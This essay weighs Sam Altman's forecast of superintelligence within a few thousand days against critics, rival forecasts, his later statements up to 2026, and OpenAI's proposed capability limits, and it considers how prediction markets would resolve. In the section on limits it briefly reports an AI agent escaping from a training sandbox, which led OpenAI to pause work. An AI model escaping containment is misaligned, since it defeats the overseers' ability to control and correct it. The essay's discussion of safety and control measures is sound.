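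The funding round doesn't explain the date, though. OpenAI had already talked of ten years in May 2023, and that period ends only a few months later than 3,000 days counted from Altman's claim. Altman has also sometimes discouraged excitement. In January 2025, he told fans to calm down after rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, as *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported. This is only mild evidence of sincerity, because expectations that a company can't meet can also hurt it.

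### Would scaling be enough?

IBM's *AI superintelligence*, an article collecting reactions to the post, quotes IBM vice president Brent Smolinski, who called the forecast "totally exaggerated" and doubted that the field was "in the right zip code". One of his reasons was that language models need the text of the whole internet to learn to hold a conversation, while a person needs a tiny fraction of that.

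This is a real difference, but definitions like RemNi's are based on what a system can do, regardless of how much it had to read first. Inefficient learning would delay superintelligence only if developers ran short of data, or if some fields had too little of it. Smolinski also thought superintelligence would require some form of consciousness. RemNi's definition doesn't mention consciousness, and chess programs beat every grandmaster even though nobody thinks they are conscious.

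Yann LeCun, then Meta's most prominent AI researcher, also thought such forecasts were premature, according to an October 2024 Wall Street Journal profile excerpted in Simple Model's *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic*. He had said in May that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat". According to another excerpt, in Mind Matters, a cat has a mental model of the physical world and a lasting memory, and LeCun didn't think today's AI was intelligent in any meaningful sense. The Journal misquoted Altman as predicting AGI, but the error hardly matters, because anyone who thinks AGI is unlikely within a few thousand days must think the same of superintelligence.

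Marcus's technical objection challenges scaling, which Altman's argument depends on. Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, interviewed Marcus about his view that large language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns". The scaling laws imply diminishing returns in one sense, because each cut in prediction error by the same proportion takes the same *multiple* of computing power. The tenth cut therefore takes far more computing power than the first. Altman needs these small gains in prediction to keep producing large gains in ability, or he needs another way to make progress.

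Less than two weeks before Altman's post, OpenAI had launched o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Developers can improve its results by giving it more time on each problem. Siegler wondered whether the launch had prompted the post, and by January 2025 Altman was calling such models the "next paradigm". By December 2025, he wrote, OpenAI had an AI that could beat "most of our smartest people at our most difficult intellectual competitions". That makes the house cat comparison look badly dated, but a more careful sceptic could still object that competitions, unlike most work, have clear rules and quick marking.

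### Those who expected it sooner

Some people thought Altman's forecast was too slow. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told IBM that superintelligence would follow soon after AGI, "in 3-4 years". That would mean 2027 or 2028, well before 2,000 days are up. The sales objection doesn't apply to Yampolskiy, who thinks a superintelligence might be impossible to control and could threaten humanity's existence.

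Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that autumn that "powerful AI" could come "as early as 2026". Lockwood, who keeps a list of such predictions, treats this as another name for superintelligence. Anthropic describes it as ability at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in *most* disciplines, which is easier to meet than RemNi's "every field". Even so, the date Amodei gave as possible is sooner than Altman's. TechSpot reported that Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, expected superintelligence to take another 20 years. Amodei and Son both had large financial stakes in AI, but their dates were about 18 years apart, so such a stake evidently doesn't push everyone towards the same forecast.

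The columnist Matthew Yglesias complained instead that Altman was "no longer even paying lip service" to the risk that AI could destroy humanity, and that the only downsides he now considered were in the labour market. If that risk is serious enough, people may decide to slow down, and the date of superintelligence will then depend on more than chips and power plants.

### What Altman said in 2025 and 2026

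Altman's next statements kept roughly to the 2024 window. In December 2024 he predicted that AGI would come sooner than most people think and matter much less, with "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence, as TIME reported. In *Reflections*, a post of 5 January 2025, he said OpenAI was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He gave no date for it, and his statement that "in the next few years, everyone will see what we see" is a prediction about public opinion.

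During 2025 he also said that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. The LessWrong user jessicata included this in a list of the year's AI predictions. The prediction is about AGI, though people can easily mistake it for a new date for superintelligence. With a "long continuation" after AGI, superintelligence would arrive in the 2030s, which is also where most readings of the original phrase end.

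His tone changed in *The Gentle Singularity*, posted on 10 June 2025. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and said humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He predicted that systems capable of "novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026 and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, but he again gave no year for superintelligence. "Close" suggests that he expected it in the early part of the window, though he did not commit to that.

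The post also leaves some doubt about how powerful a superintelligence Altman had in mind. He expects people to find new kinds of work, as they did after the industrial revolution. But a superintelligence by RemNi's definition would outthink humans, which the machines of that period could not do. Either he was imagining something less powerful, or he underestimated how different this transition would be.

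Marcus accused Altman of making "bigger and bigger promises that are harder to keep", according to Futurism, and compared him to Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed after she misled investors. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, said Altman and Amodei were making "very bold, very testable predictions". The newsletter essay that quotes him, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, added that neither financial nor prediction markets reflected such short timelines. Mollick is right that the steps predicted for 2026 and 2027 can be tested, but the prediction of superintelligence still had no date to test.

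In September 2025 Altman seemed to supply one. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article first published that month, based its headline on his interview with the German newspaper Die Welt. But he said only that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there weren't models "that do things that we ourselves cannot do". This is a confident forecast of something much easier than superintelligence, because an AI could do it by excelling in a single field.

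He then used a looser definition of superintelligence. In "another couple of years", he said, AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans can't make on their own, and that would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence". A couple of years from that interview is September 2027, only about 1,100 days after the original post, so he also moved the date earlier. The uneven AI described earlier, which proves a famous conjecture but botches most freelance jobs, might well meet this definition, but it would clearly fail RemNi's test.

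Altman made his boldest forecast in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), written for the company's anniversary on 11 December: "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence." This sets an outer limit of 4,096 days after the 2024 post, which had none, and replaces "possible" with "almost certain". The meaning of "we" may also have changed. In 2024 it most naturally meant humanity, but here Altman is writing about OpenAI's own history and prospects, so superintelligence built by a rival might not fulfil the forecast. For comparison, in April 2025 RemNi's traders put the chance of any developer building superintelligence before 2036 at 59%.

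At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) also quotes his prediction that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them. This prediction is about total capacity, though Fortune (2026) took it to mean that AI would surpass the intelligence of most humans. Billions of copies of a mediocre system could together have more capacity than humanity even if no single copy were as good as a competent doctor.

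The December and February statements are compatible, since someone can think early versions might arrive by 2028 and be nearly sure that superintelligence itself will arrive by the end of 2035. Together they move both ends of the original window earlier, though Altman is free to decide what counts as "early versions."

### A superintelligence held back

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's leaders were talking about slowing down. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that safety research wasn't good enough for labs to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", Mink reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

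Constantin (2026) summarises the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Labs would agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman want shared rules because a lab that slows down alone falls behind. They say OpenAI suffered "a real competitive cost" when it paused work on its most capable models in September. It did so after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment used for training.

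They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is another form of the prediction error in the scaling laws, and again nobody knows what score would mean a system is superintelligent.

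In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the plan a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That goes a little too far, since a limit that loosens later still restrains people now. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Until someone settles those points, Downes is right that the plan sets no limits in practice.

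The proposal makes Altman's forecast conditional. In 2024 he was "confident we'll get there", but he and Brockman now say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control.

It also complicates any bet with a deadline, because Manifold's questions depend only on whether a superintelligence exists, regardless of what delayed it. Suppose that by 2031 several labs know how to build a superintelligence and could finish one within a year, but an agreement holds them back until 2034. RemNi's question on superintelligence before 2033 would resolve NO, even though someone who predicted that the technology would be ready within 3,000 days would have been right.

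Prices can fall for the same reason. Suppose a trader gives a 60% chance that labs will be *able* to build a superintelligence before 2033, and thinks limits would stop them in a quarter of those cases. She should price the question at 45%. If the proposal persuades her that limits would stop them half the time, her price should drop to 30%, though she hasn't changed her mind about the technology.

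Labs could also use deliberate delay as an excuse for missing a deadline, claiming they would have met it had they been less cautious. Outsiders could test this by checking how close the labs' best models had come to an agreed threshold. The excuse would be credible if the models had stayed just below it for two years. If they had never come near it, the forecast was probably too optimistic.

Whether a market could resolve YES would depend largely on where the first threshold was set. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, which could still allow a system slightly better than the best humans in every field. That would be enough for a YES under RemNi's wording, but not under Bostrom's, which requires a wide margin. A threshold below human level in even one important field would prevent a YES under either.
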